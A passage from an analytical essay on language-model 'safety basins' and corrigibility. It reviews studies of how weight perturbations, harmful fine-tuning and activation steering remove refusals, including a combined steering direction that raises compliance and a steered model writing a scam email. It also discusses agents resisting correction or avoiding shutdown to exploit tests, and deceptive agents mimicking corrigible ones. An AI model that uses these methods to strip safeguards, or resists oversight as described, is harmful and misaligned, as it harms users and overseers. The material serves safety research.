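| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions | Narrower and sharper than random | Narrower and sharper than random |
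| Fine-tuning on harmful data | Rapid collapse | Similar to random |

Under random changes, Qwen2.5-7B kept a perfect safety score up to a scale of 0.001, and its mathematics and general knowledge scores did not change up to 0.0015. Its programming score fell from 88% to 74% at 0.004 and to zero at 0.006. Larger models in the same family had wider basins. The 32-billion-weight model's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion-weight model's, and the smallest model, with half a billion weights, barely had one.

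One random direction can't represent a space with billions of dimensions, so Chen and colleagues also ran a statistical test on Qwen2.5-7B. They concluded with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions leave its safety score exactly unchanged at a scale of 0.01. At 0.02, the figure was more than 65%. These scales are hard to reconcile with the programming score, which had already reached zero at 0.006, and with the description of the test, which covers scales only up to 0.003. The evidence that the basin exists is good, but its width is less certain. Even if the result at 0.01 is correct, up to a tenth of random directions could reduce safety at that scale.

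The worst-case search found no flat region. Every skill in every model had collapsed by the first step, so the curves overlap. This shows that the edge in the worst direction is closer than the first step, but not how much closer.

Harmful fine-tuning did more selective damage. Ten training steps on AdvBench taught Qwen2.5-7B to begin its replies with "Sure, here is". Moving the weights in the direction of this fine-tuning quickly made the model stop refusing, but its mathematics, programming and general knowledge declined no more than under random changes. Someone who wants a capable model without safeguards would prefer this direction to the worst-case one, which leaves the model unable to do anything.

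Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern with code. Earlier researchers had shown that training a model to write code with hidden security flaws can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. The safety basin was much narrower in the direction of the first training update on insecure code than in the direction of an update on secure code. The basin for general knowledge was about equally wide in both directions.

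The fine-tuning curves stretch a direction far beyond the point where fine-tuning stopped. One Alpaca run moved the weights by a distance of 3.1, while the plots extend to distances in the hundreds. The curves show what happens along a straight line, and longer training would probably not have followed that line.

The sharp edge also depends partly on how researchers score the answers. Peng and colleagues found that general knowledge declined gradually under random changes and concluded that only safety had a basin. Chen and colleagues found basins for all four skills when they counted successes and failures, but a smooth decline when they measured the probability the model gave to correct answers. The probability of refusal may therefore fall well before the model stops refusing. Chen and colleagues argue that the basin is not only a product of the scoring threshold, because random changes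 to Qwen2.5-7B noticeably altered the wording of its refusal without making it comply.

### An unsafe model inside the safe radius

Chen and colleagues also measured how far ordinary training moves the weights of Qwen2.5-7B. For comparison, they report that a random change with a scale of 0.003 has a length of 251.

| Change to Qwen2.5-7B | Distance |
|---|---|
| Random change at a scale of 0.003 | 251 |
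| To its official long-context version | 152 |
| Back to the pre-trained model it came from | 26 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, higher learning rate | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, lower learning rate | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuning on harmful data, very low learning rate | 0.071 |

They take these distances as evidence that ordinary fine-tuning stays inside the basin and so preserves the model's skills. However, the pre-trained model, which has not had the later training that taught Qwen2.5-7B to refuse, is only 26 away, about a tenth of the supposed radius. A directed change of 26 can therefore undo all of that training, while a typical random change almost ten times as long leaves the refusals in place, so a fine-tuned model can be within 251 of the original and still be unsafe.

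The last row may show an even larger gap. That run moved the weights about 3,500 times less than the random change did, but the paper doesn't report whether the run broke the model's safety. If it did, the stability threshold for Qwen2.5-7B's weights is at most 0.071.

### Training a wider basin

Engineers might try to make a model safer by widening its basin. Chen and colleagues pre-trained a small language model with 127 million weights, adding fresh random noise to the weights throughout training. They measured its average loss on web text, which is lower when a model predicts the text better, and compared it with the loss of a copy trained in the ordinary way. Under random changes at a scale of 0.035, the ordinary model's loss rose from 3.05 to 7.41, while the noise-trained model's rose from 3.11 to 3.52.

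The noise-trained model also forgot less when Chen and colleagues fine-tuned both models on new data. After both models' weights had moved the same distance during fine-tuning on C4, another collection of web text, the ordinary model's loss on the original text was 8.53 and the noise-trained model's was 6.69. The researchers conclude that the damage from random noise is an upper bound on the damage from benign fine-tuning.

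Their results do not support this for changes of equal length. Fine-tuning moved the weights only a hundredth as far as the random changes did, yet the noise-trained model lost far more from fine-tuning than from noise. Resistance to noise also didn't always predict which models would forget less when fine-tuned. A model trained with a mild form of dropout, which adds noise to activations, withstood random weight changes better than the ordinary model but forgot more when fine-tuned on C4.

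The experiment shows that adding noise during training can widen a small model's basin and reduce forgetting, with little downside. It can't show whether a wider basin protects refusals, because the model never had safety training and the researchers did not search for its worst-case direction. The noise-trained model also learned new material almost as quickly as the ordinary one, which helps a customer who wants to adapt a model but may equally help someone who wants to teach it harmful behavior.

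### Does safety have its own directions?

If only a few directions in weight space affected safety, engineers could block changes along them and allow all others. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such directions by subtracting the weights of an unaligned model from those of its safety-trained version, and called the difference the alignment direction. Llama 2 stayed safe when its weights moved far along this direction, but a short move in the direction of harmful fine-tuning made it unsafe. The paper calls the safe region, which is long in one direction and narrow in another, a "narrow safety basin".

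They also claim that changes perpendicular to the alignment direction are dangerous in general. This can't be right as stated, because nearly every random direction in a space with billions of dimensions is almost perpendicular to the alignment direction, and random changes usually preserve safety. Some perpendicular directions are dangerous, but knowing the alignment direction isn't enough to identify them.

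Their defense penalizes the perpendicular part of each update during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on 1,000 examples, varying the harmful share from zero to 20%. On average, the model replied unsafely to 21.5% of new malicious instructions after ordinary fine-tuning and to 4.1% with the penalty, and it learned its task equally well. Since almost all of an ordinary update is perpendicular to any single direction, the penalty may work largely by keeping updates small. It can help a company that fine-tunes models for its customers, but someone who has downloaded the weights can leave it out.

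Springer and colleagues mapped the sensitive directions in more detail by estimating how strongly small changes in each direction alter a model's safe replies. They found that most of the sensitivity lay in a few directions. They then fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and measured how much each update overlapped with those directions. When they updated all the weights, the updates from risky financial advice and bad medical advice overlapped about as much as those from openly harmful data, and the updates from ordinary datasets overlapped much less.

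However, the map did not account for all of the damage. One dataset contained 100 Alpaca instructions that look harmless but affect the weights in similar ways to harmful examples. Training on it made the models much more harmful, yet its overlap was not clearly higher than that of ordinary data. The overlap also failed to predict harm when the researchers used LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights. Blocking a fixed set of directions would therefore not reliably preserve safety. Springer and colleagues suggest that random error in their estimates may explain the Alpaca result, and that LoRA shifts the model's most important directions, so a map made before fine-tuning no longer matches them.

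### How harmless updates can bend toward danger

Fine-tuning without harmful intent falls between random noise and a deliberate attack, and its effects on safety vary widely. After Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 without any harmful examples, it gave unsafe replies to only 2.4% of malicious instructions. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on everyday instructions, and it then gave unsafe replies to most harmful requests. A failure rate measured on one collection of datasets may therefore poorly predict the rate on another.

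Springer and colleagues prove that curvature can make harmless updates dangerous, assuming three conditions. Safety must depend strongly on a few directions in weight space, the first update must be nearly perpendicular to them, and the curvature of the fine-tuning loss must turn later updates toward them.

An example with two weights, $x$ and $y$, shows how this works. Suppose both start at zero, and that safety depends only on $y$, with damage $\tfrac12\lambda y^2$. Let the fine-tuning loss be

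$$L = -x + kxy.$$

At the start, the loss slopes only in the $x$ direction, so the first update doesn't change $y$ at all. Following the slope downhill gives

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 1 - ky, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -kx.$$

Early on, $x$ is about $t$, so $y$ is about $-kt^2/2$. Substituting this into the damage gives

$$\frac{\lambda k^2 t^4}{8}.$$

The damage grows with the fourth power of training time, as it does in the general theorem. Halfway to the point where safety fails, only about 6% of the damage has occurred, so the failure looks sudden even though the process is smooth. The first update has no dangerous part to remove, so engineers would have to keep checking as training continues.

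In this example, the damage depends on the constant $k$ and never occurs if $k$ is zero. The equivalent of $k$ in a real model is the curvature coupling, which Springer and colleagues did not measure, so it may be too small to matter. Their theorem also covers only the early part of training. Every dataset they tried made the models at least somewhat more harmful, which fits the theory, but updates that overlapped with the sensitive directions from the start would have the same effect.

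### Random pushes on activations

Activation steering adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to a model's activations while it writes. Developers use it to change a model's style or behavior without retraining it. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, tested steering vectors that point in random directions. They gave open models 100 harmful requests, all of which the models refused without steering. Another language model judged the replies, and incoherent ones counted as safe.

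When their activations were pushed in 1,000 random directions, Llama-3.1-8B complied in 4.6% of all combinations of request and direction, and Qwen2.5-7B in 3.8%. For Llama, the rate ranged from 0.1% for requests involving economic harm to 13% for fraud and deception. The pushes were 75% as long as the average activation for Llama and 50% for Qwen. Even so, Llama's score on a general knowledge test fell by less than one percentage point, so the steered model was still usable. Pushes had the most effect in the middle layers and much less in the late layers.

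The number of dimensions partly explains the contrast with weights. Llama-3.1-8B's activations at one layer consist of 4,096 numbers, so about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or $1/64$, of a random push's length typically lies along any given direction. For a random change to the model's eight billion weights, the share is about $1/90{,}000$, so much less of the change points in any one dangerous direction.

Korznikov and colleagues drew the push's direction at random only once, then applied the same push to every token of the prompt and reply. An unlucky draw therefore affects the whole conversation, like the strongly correlated noise that makes the usual escape formula unreliable. Pushes drawn afresh for each token would partly cancel out, so the 4.6% figure doesn't apply to them.

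*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that steering with a random feature brought refusals close to zero for both harmful and harmless prompts, and attributes this to general disruption. A disrupted model may stop refusing because it no longer writes sensible replies, so a low refusal rate alone doesn't show that the model gives harmful answers. The rates in *The Rogue Scalpel* are better evidence because they exclude incoherent text.

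### Many exits, with something in common

Korznikov and colleagues also steered Llama-3.1-8B with 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into directions with recognizable meanings. The average compliance rate was again 4.6%. At least one request succeeded with 817 of the features, and at least five succeeded with 353. The most effective feature worked on 35 of the 100 requests. Many of the most effective features had innocent meanings, such as "brand identity" or providing a list of options. When the researchers tried the "brand identity" feature through a public steering service with its default settings, the model first refused to write a scam email and then wrote one.

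One possible explanation is that all these features happen to push against refusal. Earlier research found that a single direction in activation space largely controls whether a model refuses. Korznikov and colleagues reject this explanation because the harmful features were almost perpendicular to that direction. This is weak evidence, because in 4,096 dimensions a long push can be almost perpendicular to the refusal direction and still have a large enough component along it to affect refusal.

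The other results are more convincing. Only 18% of the features never unlocked a request. If the nearest edge of safe behavior lay in the same direction for every request, and as many features pointed away from it as toward it, at least half would never have worked. A feature that unlocked one request was also seldom much more likely than average to unlock another. So the nearest edge seems to lie in different directions for different requests, and engineers can't certify a steering vector as safe by testing it on a few of them.

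The random directions that lead out of safe behavior have something in common. Korznikov and colleagues selected random directions that had worked on one request and combined them into a single direction. On requests not used in the selection, steering with this combined direction caused about four times as much compliance as random steering, averaged over the models. The rate rose from 5.7% to 63.4% for Falcon3-7B and roughly doubled to 50.4% for Llama-3.1-70B, though the method worked less well on Qwen2.5-32B. Combining the directions presumably cancels what is peculiar to each and keeps what they share. Although each original direction was random, the selection used feedback about where safe behavior ends, so the combined direction is an adversarial disturbance.

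### Steering with no harmful intent

Developers seldom steer in random directions, and the vectors they build for ordinary purposes can do more damage than random ones. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) covers six models from three families, with 3 to 32 billion weights. In a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, a vector meant to increase "self-awareness" raised the success rate of harmful requests from 4% to 42%. With a simple jailbreak added to the prompt, the rate reached 80%. Across the six models, the paper reports increases of up to 57%.

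This resembles the earlier example in which a constant push brought the system closer to the edge, so a smaller kick could cause an escape. *Steering Externalities* (2026) proposes two ways this could happen in a language model. Steering changes the probabilities of the first few words of a reply, which often determine whether the model refuses. It also moves the activations for harmful requests closer to those for harmless ones, which leaves a smaller safety margin. A developer who tests the steered model only with plain requests might not notice this, but a user could exploit it with a weak jailbreak.

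*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) describes a search for the part of a steering vector that weakens a model's safety. Removing this part restored much of the model's safety while keeping most of the steering effect. The paper also cites earlier work in which removing the refusal direction from a vector did not fully restore safety, so the harmful part must include more than that direction. The paper's results are evidence that engineers can partly separate a given vector's harm to safety from its intended effect, but not that they can identify every dangerous direction in advance.

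### A path found by fine-tuning only limits the shortest one

Each update in harmful fine-tuning reduces the training loss, whether or not it leads directly to the edge of the safe region, and training may continue well after the model has become unsafe. Fine-tuning is therefore not equivalent to following a minimum-action path. The distance between the original weights and an unsafe fine-tuned model is only an upper bound on the stability threshold, as is the distance in the worst-case search by Chen and colleagues.

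The action is also the wrong budget for weights, because no restoring force acts on them. Moving the weights a distance $r$ at constant speed over a time $T$ takes an action of

$$\frac{r^2}{2T},$$

which can be as small as the adversary likes if it has enough time. The safety basin therefore has a width but no quasipotential barrier, and it doesn't provide the exponentially long waiting times of a true basin. Ten thousand independent random changes at a scale of 0.0001, for example, add up to one at a scale of 0.01, which is larger than the change that reduced Qwen2.5-7B's programming score to zero. For weights, distance is a more useful budget, along with the number of training steps or examples.

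For activations, the peak size of a persistent push is a better budget, because steering applies the push again at every token and later layers may partly correct it. When a push in a random direction worked, its size is an upper bound on the smallest push that could make the model comply with that request, though the true minimum may be far lower. If the edge of safe behavior were flat for a typical request, a success rate of 4.6% would put it only about 2% of the average activation length away, whereas Korznikov and colleagues used pushes of 75%. They did not search for the smallest sufficient push, so this estimate is untested.

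## Does a broad basin of corrigibility withstand a chosen disturbance?

Nothing pulls a model's weights back to safe values after someone changes them. Some AI safety researchers hope that corrigibility will provide this pull in future systems. The reference entry *Corrigibility* (2025) describes a corrigible agent as one that does not interfere when people try to correct it or their mistakes in building it, even if resisting would serve its goals. In a stronger form, the agent also helps, for example by rebuilding its shutdown button if someone destroys it. Only the stronger form gives the agent its own tendency to return to safe behavior, because an agent that merely permits correction stays where a disturbance leaves it until someone corrects it.

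### Where the pull comes from

Paul Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) uses the word broadly. A corrigible AI helps its overseers find out whether they built the right AI, understand what it is doing and stay in control of it. Christiano expects such an AI to build successors with fewer errors than its own, because even a rough picture of the overseers' preferences includes their wish for a better picture. A broad range of imperfect designs should therefore become more corrigible over successive generations.

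The broad basin argument requires the agent to be corrigible enough at the start. Christiano thinks this is feasible, because an agent doesn't need an accurate model of people's other values to predict that they want a robot to turn off when they press the off button. Judging whether a plan would mislead someone should also be easier than inventing such a plan, so he expects smarter agents to make fewer mistakes of this kind.

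We can put the argument into a simple formula. Let $e_n$ be the error in generation $n$'s preferences along one direction, scaled so that corrigibility fails when the error reaches a size of 1. If each generation removes a share $m$ of the error it inherits and a disturbance adds $w_n$, then

$$e_{n+1} = (1-m)\,e_n + w_n.$$

Suppose the disturbances are random, with a typical size of 0.05. If $m$ is zero, they add up, and the error typically reaches the edge after about 400 generations. If $m$ is 0.2, the error levels off at a typical size of 0.08, and Gaussian disturbances practically never cause an escape. An adversary who adds 0.05 in the same direction every generation can only move the error to 0.25. To force an escape, the adversary has to add more than 0.2 per generation or more than 1 at once. A basin like this would protect against weak adversaries as well as noise.

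Max Harms attributes the pull mostly to the people who build the AI. *0. CAST* (2024) proposes making corrigibility an AI's only top-level goal, because almost any other useful goal gives an agent a reason to protect that goal from change. An almost corrigible AI should therefore help its creators make it more corrigible, and their changes would gradually bring it to the center of the basin. Unlike Christiano, Harms doesn't expect this to happen automatically in systems trained to satisfy people's short-term preferences. Harms also notes that an AI that learns to be competent may learn to resist interference, and is unsure which effect would be stronger. According to Wilbin, essentially no one has tested the proposal in practice, so there is no measured value for anything like $m$.

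Christiano's argument covers honest errors about the overseer's preferences and drift between generations, as long as the agent still wants correction. Harms's version covers near misses in training that the creators can notice and fix. Neither argument shows that corrigibility would withstand a chosen disturbance. Christiano expects "probable" errors to get corrected but grants that some small changes to a mind would make it lose its corrigibility. He also sets aside whether the learned predictor is reliable outside its training distribution. He suggests adversarial training for that problem and concedes that learned corrigibility does not adequately protect against such failures, which are the ones an attacker would look for.

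### Three meanings of "broad"

A basin can be broad in that it has a large volume, a distant nearest edge or a high barrier around it. Basin stability measures volume, and when it is large, the system stays inside after most random errors. The stability threshold is the distance to the nearest edge, and a single change smaller than this can't push the system out. The height of the barrier determines how much action a sustained push needs to drive the system out.

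A basin can have an enormous volume and still have an edge close to its center. Suppose a design with a million variables is corrigible as long as one sensitive variable stays within 0.01 of its ideal value and all the others stay within 10. This basin has $10^{999{,}997}$ times the volume of one in which every variable must stay within 1. From the ideal values, a change of length 1 in a random direction typically moves the sensitive variable by only about 0.001, so its chance of causing an escape is less than one in $10^{22}$. An adversary who knows which variable to change can cause an escape with a change barely larger than 0.01.

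A distant edge doesn't guarantee a high barrier either, as with the flat safety basin in weight space. A strong pull back can make the barrier high even when the edge is close. Overseers who check an AI frequently might undo a slow push as fast as it arrives but miss a sudden one, such as a retraining run between two inspections.

Christiano's claim that probable errors get corrected is about the basin's volume, weighted by how likely each error is. Harms similarly expects the basin to be wide in typical directions, though not in all of them, and hopes that most training errors will fall where it is wide. Both hopes are reasonable for random noise, but they don't establish how far away the nearest edge is.

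Harms has since added a warning to *0. CAST* that the basin metaphor has a critical flaw. A small change to a mind's weights can greatly change how corrigible it is, and a small improvement in corrigibility may require a completely different design. Attackers change weights and inputs, so engineers can't use the basin's width, which is measured in corrigibility, to work out how large an attack must be to push a system out.

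### One mechanism for a million directions

Skeptics argue that a basin of corrigibility becomes less plausible as the number of dimensions grows. A network with a million weights can drift in a million separate directions, and it has to recover from drift in each of them and in every combination. If it had a 99.999% chance of recovering in each direction, independently of the others, its chance of recovering in all of them would be about one in 22,000.

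Defenders reply that the chances of recovery in each direction are not independent. If they were, the same reasoning would imply that an AI is unlikely to stay dangerous and that valleys are rare, since the ground at the bottom of a valley has to rise in every direction. An agent that understands its own design and wants to stay corrigible would reject any change that threatened its corrigibility, whichever weights the change involved, so this one mechanism may restore corrigibility after a disturbance in any direction. Similarly, most ways of handling a glass would break it, but the glasses in a house usually survive because people choose how to handle them.

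The skeptics agree that such mechanisms exist. Gradient descent, the usual training method, pushes all of a network's weights toward a lower loss. But nobody knows how to write a loss that measures corrigibility, because a deceptive agent can behave exactly like a corrigible one. The pull toward corrigibility would have to come from the agent's monitoring of itself, and some changes would damage that monitoring. Suppose an agent always does what its supervisor wants, except that it will never let a certain species of frog die out. It would behave corrigibly nearly all the time but resist any attempt to remove that exception.

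Random noise rarely pushes a system far in a single unprotected direction among a million, although the drift can add up over many generations. The skeptics' requirement that the system recover in every direction may be too strict for noise over a short period, but it is appropriate when an adversary can choose the direction.

A shared mechanism is also an attractive target. For example, if a space probe accepts new software by radio, engineers can repair almost any fault in its software by sending a better version. But if one bad upload makes the probe stop accepting uploads, they can't repair that fault or any later one.

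An adversary can cause an escape by weakening the mechanism without disabling it completely. In the example with generations, suppose an adversary lowers $m$ from 0.2 to 0.04. The steady push of 0.05, which could previously move the error only to 0.25, now takes it from zero past the edge in 40 generations. Random errors still almost never cause an escape, because their typical total size rises only from 0.08 to 0.18. Engineers who looked only for accidental escapes would probably not notice that the mechanism had lost most of its strength.

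The defenders' reply therefore holds against a chosen disturbance only if the adversary can't damage the mechanism enough to matter, or if something else repairs it in time. A second monitor helps little if the same change disables both. Engineers might do better with a saved earlier version of the system and a separate way to compare it with the current one, provided neither the AI nor the adversary can alter them. The engineers would also need to keep the authority and ability to restore the earlier version.

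### When the overseer is the target

An adversary can also manipulate the overseer. In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, Wei Dai notes that an overseer and a corrigible AI together form a system whose preferences may differ from what the overseer truly values. The overseer might give too much weight to a contemporary ideology, prefer advisers who reinforce existing beliefs, or not know how to handle messages that an AI has optimized for persuasion. Dai argues that to conclude a corrigible AI is safe, we seem to need a second basin, around human values, in which the overseer and the AI move toward better values together. But if that basin exists, it would also help designers who try to give an AI human values directly, which weakens Christiano's case for preferring corrigibility.

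*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) supports the distinction between the two basins by showing that corrigibility and net benefit to people are logically independent. An AI can respond to every human intervention and still produce bad outcomes. An attacker who deceives the overseer can therefore cause harm while the AI stays at the center of the basin of corrigibility, carrying out the overseer's mistaken wishes.

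One commenter on Dai's essay guesses that the basin around human values is broad if people are "appropriately careful", but very thin along some dimensions and very thick along others. Dai doubts that people will be careful enough, since hardly anyone studies the relevant questions. Another commenter thinks corrigibility at least makes wrong preferences less likely to become permanent. Dai replies that an overseer who doesn't want to hear opposing arguments could still make wrong preferences permanent.

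This last case is another attack on the correction mechanism. An overseer who believes a false claim about one policy might later see through it and correct the mistake. But if a persuader convinces the overseer that critics are not worth listening to, the overseer loses the means of correcting that mistake and many others. We can't infer the width of the basin around human values from how well people recover from ordinary misunderstandings, because a persuader would push in the directions where the basin is narrow.

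### Who would choose the disturbance?

Outside attackers are adversaries because they would push differently if the edge of the basin moved. Their easiest method against a corrigible AI may be to impersonate the people it obeys. Harms warns that corrigible AI is extremely vulnerable to misuse and that a superintelligent one must answer only to wise representatives. An attacker who takes their place doesn't have to make the AI less corrigible. A jailbreak usually affects only one conversation, because the next one starts from the same weights, but it can have a lasting effect if the AI is helping to design its successor at the time.

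Adversaries include malicious fine-tuners, and corrigibility gives an AI no reason to resist one it accepts as its overseer. *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* defines corrigibility as a tendency for AIs to let humans change their values, which lets engineers repair a model but also lets others make it worse. A company that runs the model on its own servers can refuse harmful fine-tuning jobs and restore an earlier version after an attack. But a fine-tuner who has downloaded the weights is in the creator's position and can choose never to correct the damage. Harms's argument doesn't apply here because it depends on a creator who wants the AI to become more corrigible.

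A training process acts as an adversarial disturbance if leaving the basin increases reward. For example, an AI that tells its raters what they want to hear may get slightly more reward than one that reports an unwelcome fault. "Adversarial" is mathematically correct here, but "selection pressure" is clearer because nobody is trying to cause harm. Training can also fail to produce corrigibility without this pressure. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* (2025) argues that AIs merely trained to be corrigible are likely to learn brittle proxies that look good in training but are subtly wrong.

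*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) tested several ways of making agents corrigible in one simple grid world. Agents trained by a standard method almost never behaved as intended. Small or large bonuses for accepting updates did not solve the problem, and neither did a fixed rule that made the agent accept updates through designated channels. Agents behaved as intended at a high rate when their goal was transformed to make them accept updates. The researchers then gave language models coding tasks that could be passed only by exploiting the tests. When they told a model that its goal was the transformed version of passing the tests, it no longer tried to avoid shutdown in order to exploit them. These results are evidence that the choice of goal affects corrigibility, but they don't show that either goal has a basin, because the experiments did not push a corrigible agent away from its behavior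 and measure whether it returned.

If the state includes an agent's beliefs and goals, the agent's own reasoning is part of the system's dynamics, not a disturbance. An agent that reasons its way out of corrigibility without any outside disturbance was therefore never in the basin, even if it behaved well for years.

Such an agent may have left the basin unintentionally. For example, an AI that adopts its overseer's concerns might come to care about the overseer's best friend. It might then consider that the overseer could someday turn against the friend, and decide that it would disobey an order to harm the friend. This goal drift becomes adversarial only once the agent wants to protect its new goal and looks for a way around the overseer's checks, because its plans would then change whenever the checks did. Christiano warns that this conflict can arise from a slight difference in values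 if the agent shares the overseer's long-term goals and is corrigible only as a means to them.

An agent might also defer to people only because it is unsure what they value. In the comments on *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, Jeremy Gillen, who wrote the essay, objects that such an agent stops being correctable after enough updates. A commenter replies that a good reasoner never becomes completely certain and would look for new explanations if people unexpectedly and seriously objected. That would keep the agent open to evidence, but it might still overrule its overseers if it concluded that they were confused. Its willingness to accept correction could therefore weaken without any outside disturbance.

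### Running out of visible problems

Gillen's main objection in the essay, published in December 2025, doesn't require an adversary. Gillen had argued the point with Harms a month earlier, in *AI Corrigibility Debate* (2025). Harms said corrigibility solves part of the problem, while Gillen largely agreed with the host's summary that it doesn't help at all.

Gillen compares AI developers to shipbuilders who can test a cargo ship only on a lake. They can find and fix leaks, drag and poor handling there, but the ship must survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. The builders have to predict from theory how a storm will stress the ship and which parts will have weakened by then. The AI equivalent of the storm comes after a system has helped with many research projects, improved its own design and thought deeply about its goals. Gillen thinks developers lack the theory to predict which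 hidden flaws will matter then.

Suppose a design has 100 flaws, and tests can reveal 90 of them. If each round of testing finds and fixes half of the detectable flaws that remain, an average of only 0.09 will be left after ten rounds. Further tests will almost always find nothing, but the ten flaws that tests can't reveal will still be there. The engineers therefore stop pulling the system toward the center of the basin before it gets there.

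This is a problem of distribution shift, meaning that conditions in use differ from those in testing. A storm differs from the noise the builders tested against, even though no one aims it at the weakest bolt. Gillen calls jailbreaks a weaker analogy because they involve an active adversary and developers can keep finding and patching them. An adversary could make the problem worse by deliberately creating the unusual conditions that expose a hidden flaw.

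Gillen considers several ways to keep the correction going. Better tools for inspecting a model's internals would catch more flaws, but Gillen expects the benefit to level off once the detectable ones are gone. Developers could also let the AI's situation change slowly and train against problems as they appear, but Gillen argues that an AI capable of research may recognize the tests. Reading the AI's written reasoning could help too, but it may not reveal a desire that the AI has not yet had reason to think about. Models can also plan ahead within a single step, before they write anything down.

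One commenter asks why a corrigible AI couldn't report a problem as soon as it began to notice it. Gillen grants that this could work for gradual changes, such as an AI slowly coming to know more than its overseer, but expects many changes to happen quickly once the AI turns its attention to them. The commenter points out that people often lose their religious faith in stages, with suspicions long before they stop believing. If AI goals change in a similar way, overseers may have time to intervene, but if the changes are sudden, a helpful AI may become unhelpful before it reports anything. Neither Gillen nor the commenter has measurements of how such changes happen in AI systems.

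Gillen concludes that the iterative path is "near guaranteed to fail". This is a judgment rather than a measured failure rate, and Gillen reached it by imagining different designs for an intelligent system and listing flaws that no available test would detect. Gillen acknowledges that deliberately searching for flaws may turn up implausible ones and exaggerate the risk, but also that people may overlook flaws they can't imagine. Harms has moved toward Gillen's view and now expects the feedback from testing to disappear early unless researchers develop a much better theory of how minds work. Harms still considers corrigibility a more promising target than human values, because a near miss might be recoverable.
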